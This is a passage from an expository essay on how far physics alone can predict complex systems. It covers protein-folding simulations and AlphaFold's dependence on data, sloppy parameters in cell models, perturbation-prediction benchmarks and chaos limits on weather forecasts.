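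Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues (2011), in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, ran simulations of that length on Anton, a supercomputer that their company, D. E. Shaw Research, had built for the purpose. They chose 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids that fold unusually fast, and used the same force field for all of them. Eleven folded into shapes that matched experiments. The twelfth, the Engrailed homeodomain, lost its natural shape in the simulation, so they replaced it with a related protein that folded successfully.

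They then simulated each protein near its melting temperature, where it folds and unfolds repeatedly. Each run covered between 100 microseconds and 1 millisecond, and the roughly 8 milliseconds of simulation included more than 400 folding or unfolding events. For 8 of the 12 proteins, the typical folded shape was within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of the measured one; a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The three largest errors were all in proteins made of three helices, and Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues thought a small fault in the force field might be the cause.

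These results are good evidence for the few-constants view. As *Systematic Validation of Protein Force Fields against Experimental Data* explains, the folded state of many proteins is only slightly more stable than the unfolded one, so a small error in the coefficients can make the wrong shape more stable. A force field that makes helices too stable may still fold a helical protein, but it should fail on proteins made of flat sheets. Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues folded both types with one set of a few hundred coefficients, without giving the simulation the target shape.

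But they had recently modified the force field to work better across different types of protein, so it was not derived purely from first principles. *Folding of Fourteen Small Proteins with a Residue Specific Force Field* (2014) relied even more on measured structures. Its force field reproduces how often each amino acid takes various angles in the irregular parts of known proteins. It folded a variety of small proteins, and the test set included the same 12.

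Most proteins are much longer than 80 amino acids and fold too slowly to simulate this way. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers had begun using statistical methods by around 2010, as it became clear that physics alone would not give atomic accuracy without a breakthrough such as quantum computing.

### Sequences as records of experiments

The statistical methods use the fact that most proteins have relatives. Haemoglobin, for example, has nearly the same shape in humans and fish, although many of its amino acids differ. Suppose that a positively charged amino acid at position 20 in a protein touches a negatively charged one at position 75. A mutation that makes position 20 negative would push the two apart and might ruin the protein. A second mutation that makes position 75 positive would restore the attraction. After millions of years, both combinations of opposite charges are common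 among the protein's relatives, while combinations of like charges are rare because organisms that had them tended to die out.

In an ideal case, half of a protein's relatives have a positive charge at position 20, half have a negative one, and position 75 always has the opposite charge. The mutual information between the two positions is then 1 bit, compared with zero for unrelated positions. A biologist can infer from the sequences that the two positions probably touch, without having seen the protein's shape.

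Doing this reliably takes many related sequences. A protein of 200 amino acids has 19,900 pairs of positions. If every position were randomly positive or negative, about 620 of these pairs would by chance have opposite charges in all of five sequences. With 30 sequences, the expected number falls to about 0.00002. Real sequences are messier, because they have 20 kinds of amino acid and share ancestors. Two positions that do not touch can also vary together because both touch a third.

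Related sequences are therefore data about shape. Each surviving sequence is the result of a trial in nature, and biologists only have to read the result from DNA. They rarely see the sequences that failed, because natural selection removed them.

### AlphaFold

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, combined this evidence with known structures. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes its three inputs: the sequence, a table of related sequences lined up position by position, and the structures of a few relatives, if any are known. One part of the network repeatedly updates two tables, one of the related sequences and one of the relations between every pair of positions. Its design encourages geometrically consistent answers: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. Another part starts with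 every amino acid at the same point and moves each into place. The network then takes its own output as input and refines it several times.

The geometry contains no measured numbers, but the network has about 93 million parameters learned in training. It was trained on the structures that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by April 2018. Scientists had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins by the time of the paper, and Jumper and colleagues note that determining a single one can take months or years. The largest database that AlphaFold searches for related proteins covers 2.2 billion sequences. Jumper and colleagues also used an early version of the network to predict structures for 355,993 sequences, then trained the final version on a mixture of these predictions and measured structures. This improved its accuracy considerably without any new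 measurements, because the early version's training had not captured all the information in the existing records.

The main test was CASP, a contest held every two years in which participants predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* recounts that accuracy improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016, and that participants still could not predict the structures of difficult proteins well. At the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2 had a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next best of the 146 entries. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* reports that nearly two-thirds of AlphaFold 2's predictions were comparable in accuracy to experimental structures. On 3,144 later protein chains with no close relative among the training structures, its median error was 1.46 ångströms.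 Predicting the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids took about a minute on one graphics processor.

AlphaFold's accuracy fell substantially when a protein had fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than about 100 improved it only slightly. When Jumper and colleagues removed two large databases of sequences, many of them from microbes in soil and seawater, the average score on the contest proteins fell by 6.1 points out of 100. Most proteins' scores barely changed, but a few fell by more than 20 points.

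ESMFold, a system from Meta, predicts structures with a language model trained on protein sequences, without looking up a protein's relatives. During training, the model learned many of the patterns that AlphaFold finds in relatives. ESMFold has predicted more than 600 million structures, according to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026). *AI for Biologists* (2026) points out that such language models group amino acids by electric charge and by how they interact with water, although nobody gave them these properties. The models also detect which amino acids touch, but *AI for Biologists* attributes this to such pairs mutating together and holds that the models do not represent the forces that make a chain fold.

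### Whether it was the data

In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky recalled critics asking how he knew that even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized supercomputers, and remarked that this objection had become less common since AlphaFold 2. He was right that it was a mistake to treat folding as hopeless for any realistic computer. Levinthal's number, like the 10⁸⁴ for table salt, ruled out only the most direct method.

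Others reply that decades of laboratory work solved the problem, with AlphaFold as the last step. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971, and everything AlphaFold learned about shapes came from it, directly or through the network's own predictions. AlphaFold's success therefore shows how much is possible without new data on a given protein, but does not support the idea that structures can be predicted without any data.

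AlphaFold 2 may not have needed all those structures. Researchers who built OpenFold, an open copy of AlphaFold 2, retrained it on small random samples of them. With about 1,000 protein chains, less than 1 percent of the usual number, it was roughly as accurate as the best system in the 2018 contest, though it could still use all the related sequences. A better learner might need even fewer measured structures, and the simulations of small proteins suggest that one with enough computing power could manage with almost none.

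Researchers also disagree about what the network learned. In 2022 James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov tested AlphaFold 2 by giving it candidate shapes for a protein but no related sequences, and found that its confidence was good at distinguishing accurate shapes from inaccurate ones. They proposed that it had learned an approximate energy function from the known structures, and used the related sequences mainly to find where to search. On this account, AlphaFold has learned some physics, or at least a good substitute for it, and the billions of sequences mostly reduce the computation needed.

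But AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein is most likely to have in the Protein Data Bank, which may not be the shape its chain would take on its own. Jumper and colleagues report that it correctly predicts proteins that fold only around a haem group, a small molecule containing iron, even though the haem is not among its inputs. Such proteins appear in the data bank with their haem. These predictions are useful to biologists, but a perfect simulation of the chain without haem would give a different shape.

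### Altered proteins

A model that has learned physics should change its predictions when a protein changes in a way that matters. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested this on AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems, which predict the combined structure of a protein and a ligand, a smaller molecule that attaches to it. One test used the enzyme CDK2 and its ligand ATP, which carries energy in cells. AlphaFold 3 placed ATP within 0.2 ångströms of its measured position.

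Masters and colleagues then replaced all 11 amino acids that hold ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, with the bulky phenylalanine, which should fill the pocket, or with amino acids of roughly opposite properties. AlphaFold 3 and the other systems mostly kept ATP in or near the pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping. When Masters and colleagues made the same kinds of change in a standard set of 285 proteins with ligands, AlphaFold 3 left the ligand in place in more than half of the cases it had originally predicted correctly.

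They checked the predictions against force-field simulations, in which ATP spent 61 percent of the time in the natural pocket, 42 percent in the glycine version and none in the other two. The predictions that left ATP in the last two pockets were therefore wrong, but those that left it in the glycine pocket may not have been. Chemistry did have some effect on the predictions. When Masters and colleagues kept adding positive charge to the ligand, AlphaFold 3 eventually moved it partly out of a pocket that should repel it.

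They suggest that the model fails because most of its input stays the same. After 11 changes, a database search still finds the same relatives with the same intact pocket. These evolutionary data describe proteins that work, so they mislead the model in such cases.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) made much larger changes to 200 proteins, choosing mutations meant to be as disruptive as possible. When 40 percent of the amino acids were replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall fold, on average, for single-chain proteins. It also predicted the same fold for most of these proteins when 10 percent of their amino acids were removed. ESMFold's predictions changed after far fewer mutations.

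Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody made these mutants in a laboratory, so their real shapes are unknown. Natural relatives often share a fold even when more than half of their amino acids differ, but natural selection has removed the harmful differences. Stronger evidence comes from 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch folds. Feldman and colleagues mutated the regions that cause the switch, and AlphaFold 3 still mostly predicted the original shape. They note that AlphaFold 3 was trained almost entirely on stable, natural proteins, so it had little chance to learn what makes a protein lose its structure.

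*Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern, 2026) avoided the problem of unknown shapes by using 6,967 cases in which crystallographers had measured the structures of both a natural protein and a mutant that differed by one amino acid. Most mutations changed the structure no more than it varies between repeated measurements of the same protein, so a model that predicts no change is usually nearly right. AlphaFold 3's predictions of how much the structure changed at the mutated position had a correlation of about 0.55 with the measured changes across all cases (R² of about 0.3), and about 0.2 among mutations with large effects (R² of about 0.04).

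A correlation usually drops when it is calculated over only part of the range, which could explain some of that decline. But Liu and colleagues found a single physical quantity whose correlation with the change was about 0.6 and did not drop. It measures how much the mutation alters the water-accessible area of each nearby amino acid. Calculating it, though, requires the structure of the mutant, which is what one wants to predict.

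### Proteins and ligands without relatives

Proteins with no known relatives test the same question without evolutionary data. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* simulated the evolution of random sequences, using ESMFold to assess which ones folded. For 83 of the 200 resulting proteins, AlphaFold 3 predicted a structure with confidence above 80 out of 100, despite having few or no relatives to use. It usually failed on new folds. For one of these, its confidence was 41.6, compared with 91.1 for ESMFold. Adding a table of relatives from the simulated evolution raised AlphaFold 3's confidence to 95.9.

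This shows how much AlphaFold 3 depends on relatives to predict an unfamiliar fold, but not that the final structure is right. Nobody has measured these proteins, and ESMFold selected the relatives, so AlphaFold 3's prediction was not independent of ESMFold.

*The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) takes the models' poorer results on long proteins as another sign that they have not learned physics, since the same physics applies at any length. This argument is weaker because longer chains have far more possible shapes, and physics-based simulations also do worse on them.

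The dependence on data is clearest for drugs. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 percent of ligands correctly in PoseBusters, a common test. But Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, found that 87 percent of its cases closely resembled training examples. They assembled 2,600 newer structures of proteins with ligands and sorted them by similarity to their closest training example. The success rates of AlphaFold 3 and three similar systems rose steadily with similarity. For the structures most similar to training examples, copying the ligand's position from the closest example worked nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 by one common measure.

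When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a conventional physics-based program the measured shape of the pocket, it placed familiar and unfamiliar ligands about equally well, so the unfamiliar cases were not physically harder. The program can't be used this way to make real predictions, because measuring the pocket's shape with the ligand in it also reveals where the ligand goes. Boltz-2, a newer system, was trained on over 25,000 more entries from the Protein Data Bank than its predecessor but did not do noticeably better on unfamiliar cases.

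Predicted protein structures can still be very useful in the search for drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* cites studies in which researchers used a physics-based program to look for new ligands, with either AlphaFold 2's predicted structures of the protein or measured ones. The predicted and measured structures led to similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality.

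Škrinjar and colleagues accept that AlphaFold 2, which could draw on billions of sequences to predict protein shapes, generalises to proteins unlike those with known structures, except where relatives are lacking. They contrast this with ligands, for which current systems have no comparable source of data. These systems do somewhat better on molecules similar to amino acids or to common helper molecules in cells, which appear in many known structures. A newly invented drug has no evolutionary history, so its developers have to test it themselves or calculate the outcome.

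## Magnets and living cells, where most coefficients do not matter

A drug acts inside a cell, where thousands of kinds of protein react with one another, each reaction at its own rate. A model of even a small part of this network can have dozens of coefficients. A prediction may not need an accurate value for every one, because many systems with a large number of parameters behave as if they had only a few. Physicists first worked out how this happens for magnets and fluids.

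### The same exponent in water and magnets

At 100 °C, liquid water is about 1,600 times as dense as the steam above it. In a strong sealed container, the difference shrinks as the water gets hotter, and it vanishes at 374 °C, the critical temperature T_c. Just below T_c, the difference in density follows

ρ_liquid − ρ_gas ≈ B(T_c − T)^β

with β about 0.326. Halving the distance to T_c therefore reduces the difference by about 20 percent.

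Carbon dioxide has a critical temperature of 31 °C and xenon one of about 17 °C, but both have the same β as water. The same formula, with the same exponent, also describes how a uniaxial magnet loses its magnetic order as it warms to its critical temperature. In such a magnet, the crystal makes each atom's magnetic axis point either up or down. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* lists other systems that share the exponent, including polymer solutions, protein solutions, and pairs of liquids at the point where they begin to mix. Physicists call this agreement universality.

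T_c and B still differ from one substance to the next. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions of space, whether the forces have a short range, and how many directions the atomic magnets can take, but not on the kind of atom or the constants of nature. For example, β is about 0.37 in magnets whose atoms can point any way in three dimensions.

Physicists can therefore calculate β from the simplest system with the right features, usually the Ising model, a grid of arrows that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) uses a method that does not need the grid, called the conformal bootstrap. It starts from the fact that a system at its critical point looks the same at every magnification, and rules out all exponents that would make the theory contradict itself. The paper reports a value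 of 0.62997097 ± 0.00000012 for the exponent ν, which describes how the typical size of the ordered patches grows near T_c. Together with another exponent from the same calculation, this gives β = 0.3264. According to *Seven- and eight-loop critical exponents of the three-dimensional Ising model* (2026), the bootstrap is still the most precise method.

Experiments are much less precise. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* finds that they agree with the theory apart from small discrepancies. In fluids, one experiment measured β as 0.324 and another as 0.341, each with a stated error of 0.002. The second value differs from the theoretical value by about seven times its stated error, but few physicists would conclude that the theory is wrong, because so many other systems agree with it.

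Critical exponents are the best example of the few-constants view. Someone who knows only that a fluid has short-range forces and a critical point can predict the exponent β to four digits without measuring the fluid.

### How parameters grow and fade

The explanation comes from coarse-graining, which means describing a system in less and less detail. In the early 1970s, Kenneth Wilson turned the idea into a method of calculation called the renormalization group.

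The parameters of an Ising model on a cubic grid are the strength with which neighbouring arrows tend to agree and the strength of any outside magnetic field. A realistic magnet has many more, such as the couplings between second neighbours, third neighbours and groups of four. We divide the grid into blocks of 2 × 2 × 2 arrows and replace each block with one arrow that points the way most of its members do. These new arrows form a coarser grid. We then find the parameter values for which a model on this coarser grid reproduces the statistics of the blocks, and repeat both steps.

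Near the critical point, each round multiplies certain combinations of the parameters by fixed factors. The distance from the critical temperature, t = (T − T_c)/T_c, grows by a factor of about 3.0, and the outside field by about 5.6. Every other combination shrinks, the slowest to about 56 percent of its previous size. After ten rounds, each block is 1,024 atoms wide, t has grown about 60,000-fold, and the slowest-shrinking combination is about 300 times smaller. Two magnets with different couplings between their atoms therefore end up with practically the same description, apart from t and the field.

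The factor of 3.0 also determines the exponent ν. Let ξ be the typical width of an ordered patch, counted in blocks. Each round triples t and doubles the width of the blocks, which halves ξ. So ξ(3t) = ½ξ(t). If ξ is proportional to t^−ν, then 3^−ν = ½, which gives ν = ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63.

Nobody has proved universality for real materials in general, although the evidence for it is very strong. The theory also doesn't specify how close to the critical point a system has to be for universality to hold. In some fluids made of charged particles, experiments seemed to show a different set of exponents, and physicists argued for years about whether the long range of electrical forces was the reason. *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory* describes a consensus that these fluids have the same exponents as water and xenon, but that the range of temperatures where this can be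 seen may be extremely small. The width of that range depends on the coefficients whose effects fade near the critical point.

Most engineering happens far from a critical point. For water at 200 °C, no coefficient has an effect small enough to ignore, and the international standard formula for the properties of water and steam has 56 terms with fitted coefficients.

### Stiff and sloppy combinations

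Away from critical points there is no general theory of which parameters matter. For a given model and a given set of measurements, however, anyone can calculate it. Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry for multiparameter models*, illustrate this with the sum of two decaying quantities. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of two radioactive substances and a detector registers only the total that remains:

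y(t) = e^(−θ₁t) + e^(−θ₂t)

The true decay rates are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 1.2 per hour. An experimenter measures y after one hour and again after two, each time with a typical error σ.

The Fisher information matrix describes how much such data reveal about the parameters. If a model gives the data x a probability p(x|θ), the entries of the matrix are

g_μν = Σₓ p(x|θ) (∂log p/∂θ_μ)(∂log p/∂θ_ν)

For measurements with independent, normally distributed errors of size σ, this becomes

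g_μν = (1/σ²) Σₜ (∂y/∂θ_μ)(∂y/∂θ_ν)

An entry is large if small changes in the parameters shift the predictions by much more than the error.

Here the derivative with respect to either rate is −te^(−θt). For θ₁ it is −0.368 at one hour and −0.271 at two, and for θ₂ it is −0.301 and −0.181. In units of 1/σ², the matrix entries are g₁₁ = 0.2086, g₁₂ = 0.1599 and g₂₂ = 0.1236. The eigenvectors of such a matrix are perpendicular directions in the space of parameters, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. The data determine the combination of parameters along an eigenvector to within about 1/√λ. The eigenvalues here are 0.332 and 0.00066, which differ by a factor of about 500, so the data determine one combination about 22 times as precisely as the other.

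If σ is 0.001, the experimenter learns 0.79θ₁ + 0.61θ₂ to within 0.0017, but 0.61θ₁ − 0.79θ₂ only to within 0.039. People who work on such models call the first combination stiff and the second sloppy. The sloppy combination is harder to measure because the total hardly changes when one substance decays a little faster and the other a little slower.

Each rate remains uncertain by 0.02 to 0.03, but the predicted total after an hour and a half is accurate to 0.0008, slightly better than a single measurement, because it depends almost entirely on the stiff combination.

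The size of an eigenvalue depends partly on the choice of units. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015) points out that giving one rate in kilohertz instead of hertz changes the eigenvalues but not the predictions. Biologists usually avoid the problem by comparing percentage changes. Quinn and colleagues also describe a measure that does not depend on units. They consider the set of all predictions a model can make with any parameters, and measure how wide this set is in different directions. For many models, each width is smaller than the previous one by a roughly constant factor, so the set is shaped like a ribbon, much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick. For some types of model they can prove that this must happen, because a smooth curve that has to pass through a few measured points can vary little between them, however many parameters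 its formula contains.

### Forty-eight unknown rates

Brown, Hill and colleagues at Cornell University found the same pattern in a model of a living cell, described in *The statistical mechanics of complex signaling networks*. They studied cells from a tumour of the rat adrenal gland. A growth factor called EGF makes these cells divide, while another, NGF, makes them develop into something like nerve cells. Both activate a protein called Erk, EGF briefly and NGF for much longer. The model has 28 differential equations and 48 rate parameters, few of which anyone had measured precisely. Even a rate measured in a test tube can be quite different inside a cell.

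Brown and colleagues fitted the 48 parameters to 68 data points. They used a random search that favours good fits to collect 704 sets of parameter values, and made every prediction with all of them rather than relying on a single best fit. Many physicists would distrust a single fit with so many parameters. If the sets agree on a prediction, the data determine it even though they do not determine the parameter values. Otherwise, more data are needed.

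Each parameter's plausible values spanned more than a factor of 50. The parameter sets still gave very similar predictions of how EGF would activate Erk in cells where a drug had blocked one branch of the network, and experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions.

*Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) then examined 17 published models of daily rhythms, metabolism, cell division and other processes. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters, and all were sloppy. In all but one, the largest eigenvalue was over a million times the smallest, so the data would determine the stiffest combination of parameters more than 1,000 times as precisely as the sloppiest. The eigenvalues fell off steadily, with no clear line between combinations that matter and ones that don't.

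More data of the same kind would not help much. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precisely each model's parameters could be determined from 100 data points per parameter, with 10 percent errors, if the model were exactly right. In most of the models, many parameters would still be uncertain by more than 100 percent.

Gutenkunst and colleagues tested whether measuring the parameters one at a time would work for the growth-factor model, where 24 of the 48 parameters affect the prediction about Erk. To match the accuracy of the original fit, an experimenter would have to measure all 24 to within 25 percent. The researchers describe even one such measurement in a living cell as challenging. If just one parameter were left unmeasured and known only to within a 1,000-fold range, the prediction would probably be useless; this was the case for about 18 of the 24.

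Fitting a model to the behaviour of the whole cell can give better predictions than measuring each parameter separately, because nearly every stiff combination of parameters (one that strongly affects the model's behaviour) involves many of them. The fit restricts these combinations directly and lets the individual parameters vary together. Separate measurements have separate errors, which do not cancel in the stiff combinations.

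The same applies to rates calculated from first principles, which is a problem for the idea that a strong reasoner could predict a cell's behavior from physics alone. At body temperature, a 25 percent error in a reaction's rate corresponds to an error of about 0.14 kcal/mol in its energy barrier. The wavefunction calculations that supplied Skala's training data agree with experiments to within about 1 kcal/mol, and only for small molecules. A calculation for 24 reactions between proteins would need to be about seven times as accurate, unless its errors happened to cancel, whereas 68 measurements of the whole cell were enough to make the prediction.

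### Why the details drop out

Universality and sloppiness look alike because in both, a few combinations of parameters matter and the rest hardly do. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013) showed how closely the two are related in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, by calculating the Fisher information matrix at different levels of detail.

Machta and colleagues first considered a particle that hops along a line. At each step it can stay where it is or move by up to three places in either direction, and seven parameters give the probabilities. After a single step, the positions of many particles reveal all seven parameters equally well, so none of them is sloppy. After many steps, the outcome depends mainly on whether particles appear or disappear, on their average drift and on how fast they spread. These are the three terms of the ordinary diffusion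 equation. As the number of steps grows, the other details of the hops become harder to infer and less useful for prediction. Machta and colleagues remark that the bond angle of a water molecule can't be worked out from a measurement of diffusion and isn't needed to predict diffusion.

The second example was a flat Ising model of 64 × 64 arrows at its critical point, with 13 parameters. When an observer sees every arrow, two eigenvalues are large and the others are similar to one another. Machta and colleagues then let the observer see only half of the arrows, then a quarter, and so on. The two large eigenvalues, which correspond to temperature and the external field, hardly changed, while the others shrank by at least a fixed factor at each stage. The parameter combinations that grow under coarse-graining are therefore the ones that remain stiff.

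On this account, sloppiness comes from observing the collective result of many small events, not from the cell or magnet alone. This is also why a biologist with only rough values for most rates can often build a useful model. According to Gutenkunst and colleagues, the biologist can tune such a model to reality by adjusting one key parameter for each stiff direction.

Machta and colleagues mention one limit of the comparison. An ordered patch near a critical point is far larger than an atom, and this gap in size lets physicists remove the details systematically. Biology often has no such gap. The comparison is also limited because theory supplies the value of β for the fluid, while for the cell, the theory of sloppy models shows only that few combinations matter. Researchers still have to obtain the values of those combinations from data.

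### Experiments designed to find the parameters

The claims about sloppiness led to a broad discussion about whether models of living things have fundamental limits, according to *Reverse engineering and identification in systems biology*. Joshua Apgar and three colleagues challenged the claims most directly in 2010. They used a computer to search through many possible experiments on the growth-factor model, which has 48 parameters. The experiments varied the doses of the growth factors and made various genes more or less active. No single experiment could determine all the parameters, but a set of five could.

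The two radioactive substances show why this works. If the experimenter separates them and measures the first one alone after an hour, the error in θ₁ falls from 0.024 to 0.0027. The sloppiness came from measuring only the total. Gutenkunst and colleagues had already accepted that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would remove it, as had Machta and colleagues.

White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) replied in *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems* that the argument assumes a correct model. Models of cells leave out many reactions, but this does little harm in ordinary experiments because the remaining parameters can be adjusted to compensate. An unusual experiment chosen to reveal a sloppy combination may also make an omitted reaction matter, and then the model no longer fits. White and colleagues found that such a model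 could have accurate parameter values and still predict worse than when it was sloppy.

Both sides seem to be right, but about different kinds of model. Apgar and colleagues showed that experiments can in principle determine the parameters of a correct model, while White and colleagues were concerned with the models people can write down. A predictor needs experiments in either case. Designed experiments are more informative than ordinary ones, and a better reasoner could presumably choose them better, but running them still means collecting new data.

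Sloppy models are limited mainly in which questions they can answer. According to *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, a prediction is reliable as long as it depends on the same stiff combinations as the data. In the radioactive sample, the prediction for the total after an hour and a half had an error of 0.0008. If someone removes the second substance at the start, the model gives 0.223 for the amount of the first left at the same moment, with an error of 0.008. The error is ten times as large because the answer now depends on θ₁ alone, and therefore on a sloppy combination.

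Medicine consists largely of such interventions. A drug that blocks one enzyme, or a treatment that switches off one gene, changes a cell in a way that may be hard to predict from measurements of undisturbed cells.

### Genes that nobody has switched off

In experiments called perturbation screens, biologists can now switch individual genes off, or make them more active, in thousands of cells at once, and then measure the activity of nearly all the other genes. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. A model that predicted the results would save a lot of work.

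GEARS, a network that uses existing knowledge about how genes are related, was one of the first attempts to predict the effects of genetic perturbations with deep learning. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reports that, for genes not perturbed in the training data, it did better than an earlier network, better than a model of gene regulation, and better than assuming that nothing changes. Other groups built foundation models, which are general-purpose networks trained on millions of cells, most of them unperturbed. The developers of two of these, scGPT and scFoundation, also claimed that their models could predict the effects of perturbations.

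Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models, GEARS and one other network with very simple rules. They first used an experiment on leukaemia cells in which biologists had made 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes more active. They trained the networks on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and tested them on the other half. The simple rule for a pair of genes A and B was to add their separate effects:

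y_AB = y_A + y_B − y₀

where y is the measured activity of the other genes and y₀ is their activity in undisturbed cells. The rule has no fitted coefficients and uses no data on pairs. All seven networks had substantially larger errors.

Adding the effects works because most genes do not interact detectably. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that a pair changed the activity of another gene by clearly more or less than the sum in 5,035 of 124,000 possible cases, or about 4 percent. These cases make experiments on pairs worthwhile, and the additive rule misses them by definition. The networks were no better at finding them than the assumption that nothing changes. A biologist can therefore skip most experiments on pairs, but only after measuring the single genes.

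The harder task is to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that nobody has perturbed before. For every new gene, the simplest rule predicted the average result of all the perturbations in the training data. Another simple rule was a linear model that describes each gene by ten numbers. On three datasets, none of the networks tested was consistently better than either rule. For most genes, three of the foundation models made the same prediction regardless of which gene was perturbed.

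Other groups found much the same. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), of the drug company Pfizer, reported in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning methods. In *Systema*, which used ten datasets, averages did about as well as GEARS, scGPT and a third network.

The success of the average is roughly what work on sloppy models would suggest. Cells may respond to many different disturbances in a few common ways, such as growing more slowly, and an average captures those well. It can't capture what distinguishes one gene from another, which is what someone looking for a drug target wants to know.

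For this reason, some researchers argue that the comparisons use the wrong measure of success. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues mainly used the distance between predicted and measured activity over the 1,000 most active genes. On such a measure, a prediction close to the average can score better than one further from it that gets the important differences partly right. They got the same overall result with several other measures, but more recent comparisons have found measures on which foundation models do better. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review that covers both sets of results, concludes that "the jury is still out" and advises choosing the measure to suit the purpose of the predictions.

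The kind of data may matter more than the kind of model. In the comparison by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, a linear model trained with data on each perturbation from a separate experiment consistently beat all the other methods on the harder task. In two of the three tests, that experiment used another type of cell. Training on millions of mostly undisturbed cells brought only a small benefit. The linear model needs no new data on a gene, but someone must already have perturbed that gene in the earlier experiment.

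Undisturbed cells are less informative because they don't show which genes control which. If two genes are always active together, the first may control the second, the second may control the first, or a third may control both. All three possibilities fit the observations, but they don't all predict the same result if someone switches off the first gene. We cannot tell them apart by reasoning without other information. AlphaFold had such information about protein shapes from the sequences that evolution had tested. DNA sequences and natural differences between people provide some information of this kind about gene control, but nobody has yet shown that it can replace perturbation experiments.

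Developers have begun to train networks directly on perturbation data. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* presents a network trained on many experiments, involving both drug and genetic perturbations. The paper reports that it predicts the results of experiments left out of its training better than GEARS and the foundation models do. More data of this kind may eventually give deep networks a clear advantage.

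As of mid-2026 they did not have one. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports results on four datasets for an easier task, in which the model predicts a stimulus's effect on one group of cells from its known effect on other groups. A method without a neural network did at least as well as the deep models it was compared with.

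## Weather forecasts and the limits set by the starting state

Biologists still have to find out which genes control which, but meteorologists have known the main laws of the atmosphere since the nineteenth century. Air obeys Newton's laws of motion and conserves mass and energy, and its pressure depends on its temperature and density. Forecasters are mainly short of measurements of the air's present condition, which matters so much because the atmosphere is chaotic.

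### The forecast horizon

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If two copies of the system begin a small distance δ apart, the distance between them after a time t is on average about

ε(t) = δe^(λt)

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, gives the rate at which errors grow. Suppose that a forecast is useful until its error reaches Δ. Setting δe^(λT) = Δ and solving for T gives the horizon of the forecast:

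T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The starting error δ appears only inside a logarithm, so better measurements extend the forecast horizon only a little. If errors double every two days, halving the starting error adds two days, and making it a thousand times smaller adds only about 20. For a pendulum, by contrast, measuring the period ten times more precisely lets us predict its position for ten times as long.

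Pinball shows why errors grow exponentially, because each bounce off a round bumper multiplies the error. Suppose the ball hits a bumper of radius R at a small distance δ from the expected point. The surface there is tilted by an angle δ/R relative to the surface at the expected point, so the ball's direction after the bounce is off by 2δ/R. After travelling a further distance d, the ball is about δ(1 + 2d/R) from its expected path. If the next bumper is two radii away, the error has grown fivefold when the ball reaches it.

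With a factor of 5 per collision, the number of collisions a player can predict is

n = ln(Δ/δ)/ln 5

A player who knows the ball's position to 1 millimetre and can tolerate an error of 25 millimetres can predict two collisions. Measuring 10,000 times more precisely adds only ln(10,000)/ln 5 = 5.7 collisions. Knowing the position to the width of an atom would bring the total to 12. Quantum mechanics sets a final limit, because nobody can know both the position and the speed of an object exactly. For an 80-gram ball, this leaves an uncertainty of about 10⁻¹⁷ metres between one collision and the next, a hundredth of the width of a proton, which limits the prediction to about 22 collisions. The player would also have to know the shape and position of every bumper just as precisely.

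### From observations to a forecast

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) produces some of the most accurate global forecasts. Its physical model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into about 900 million cells, each about 9 kilometres wide, in 137 layers. A forecast starts from the temperature, humidity, wind and several other quantities in each cell, which comes to several billion numbers. ECMWF uses tens of millions of observations a day, from satellites, aircraft, balloons, ships and weather stations. These are far too few to determine the starting state directly, and most of the satellites measure radiation, from which ECMWF has to infer temperature and humidity.

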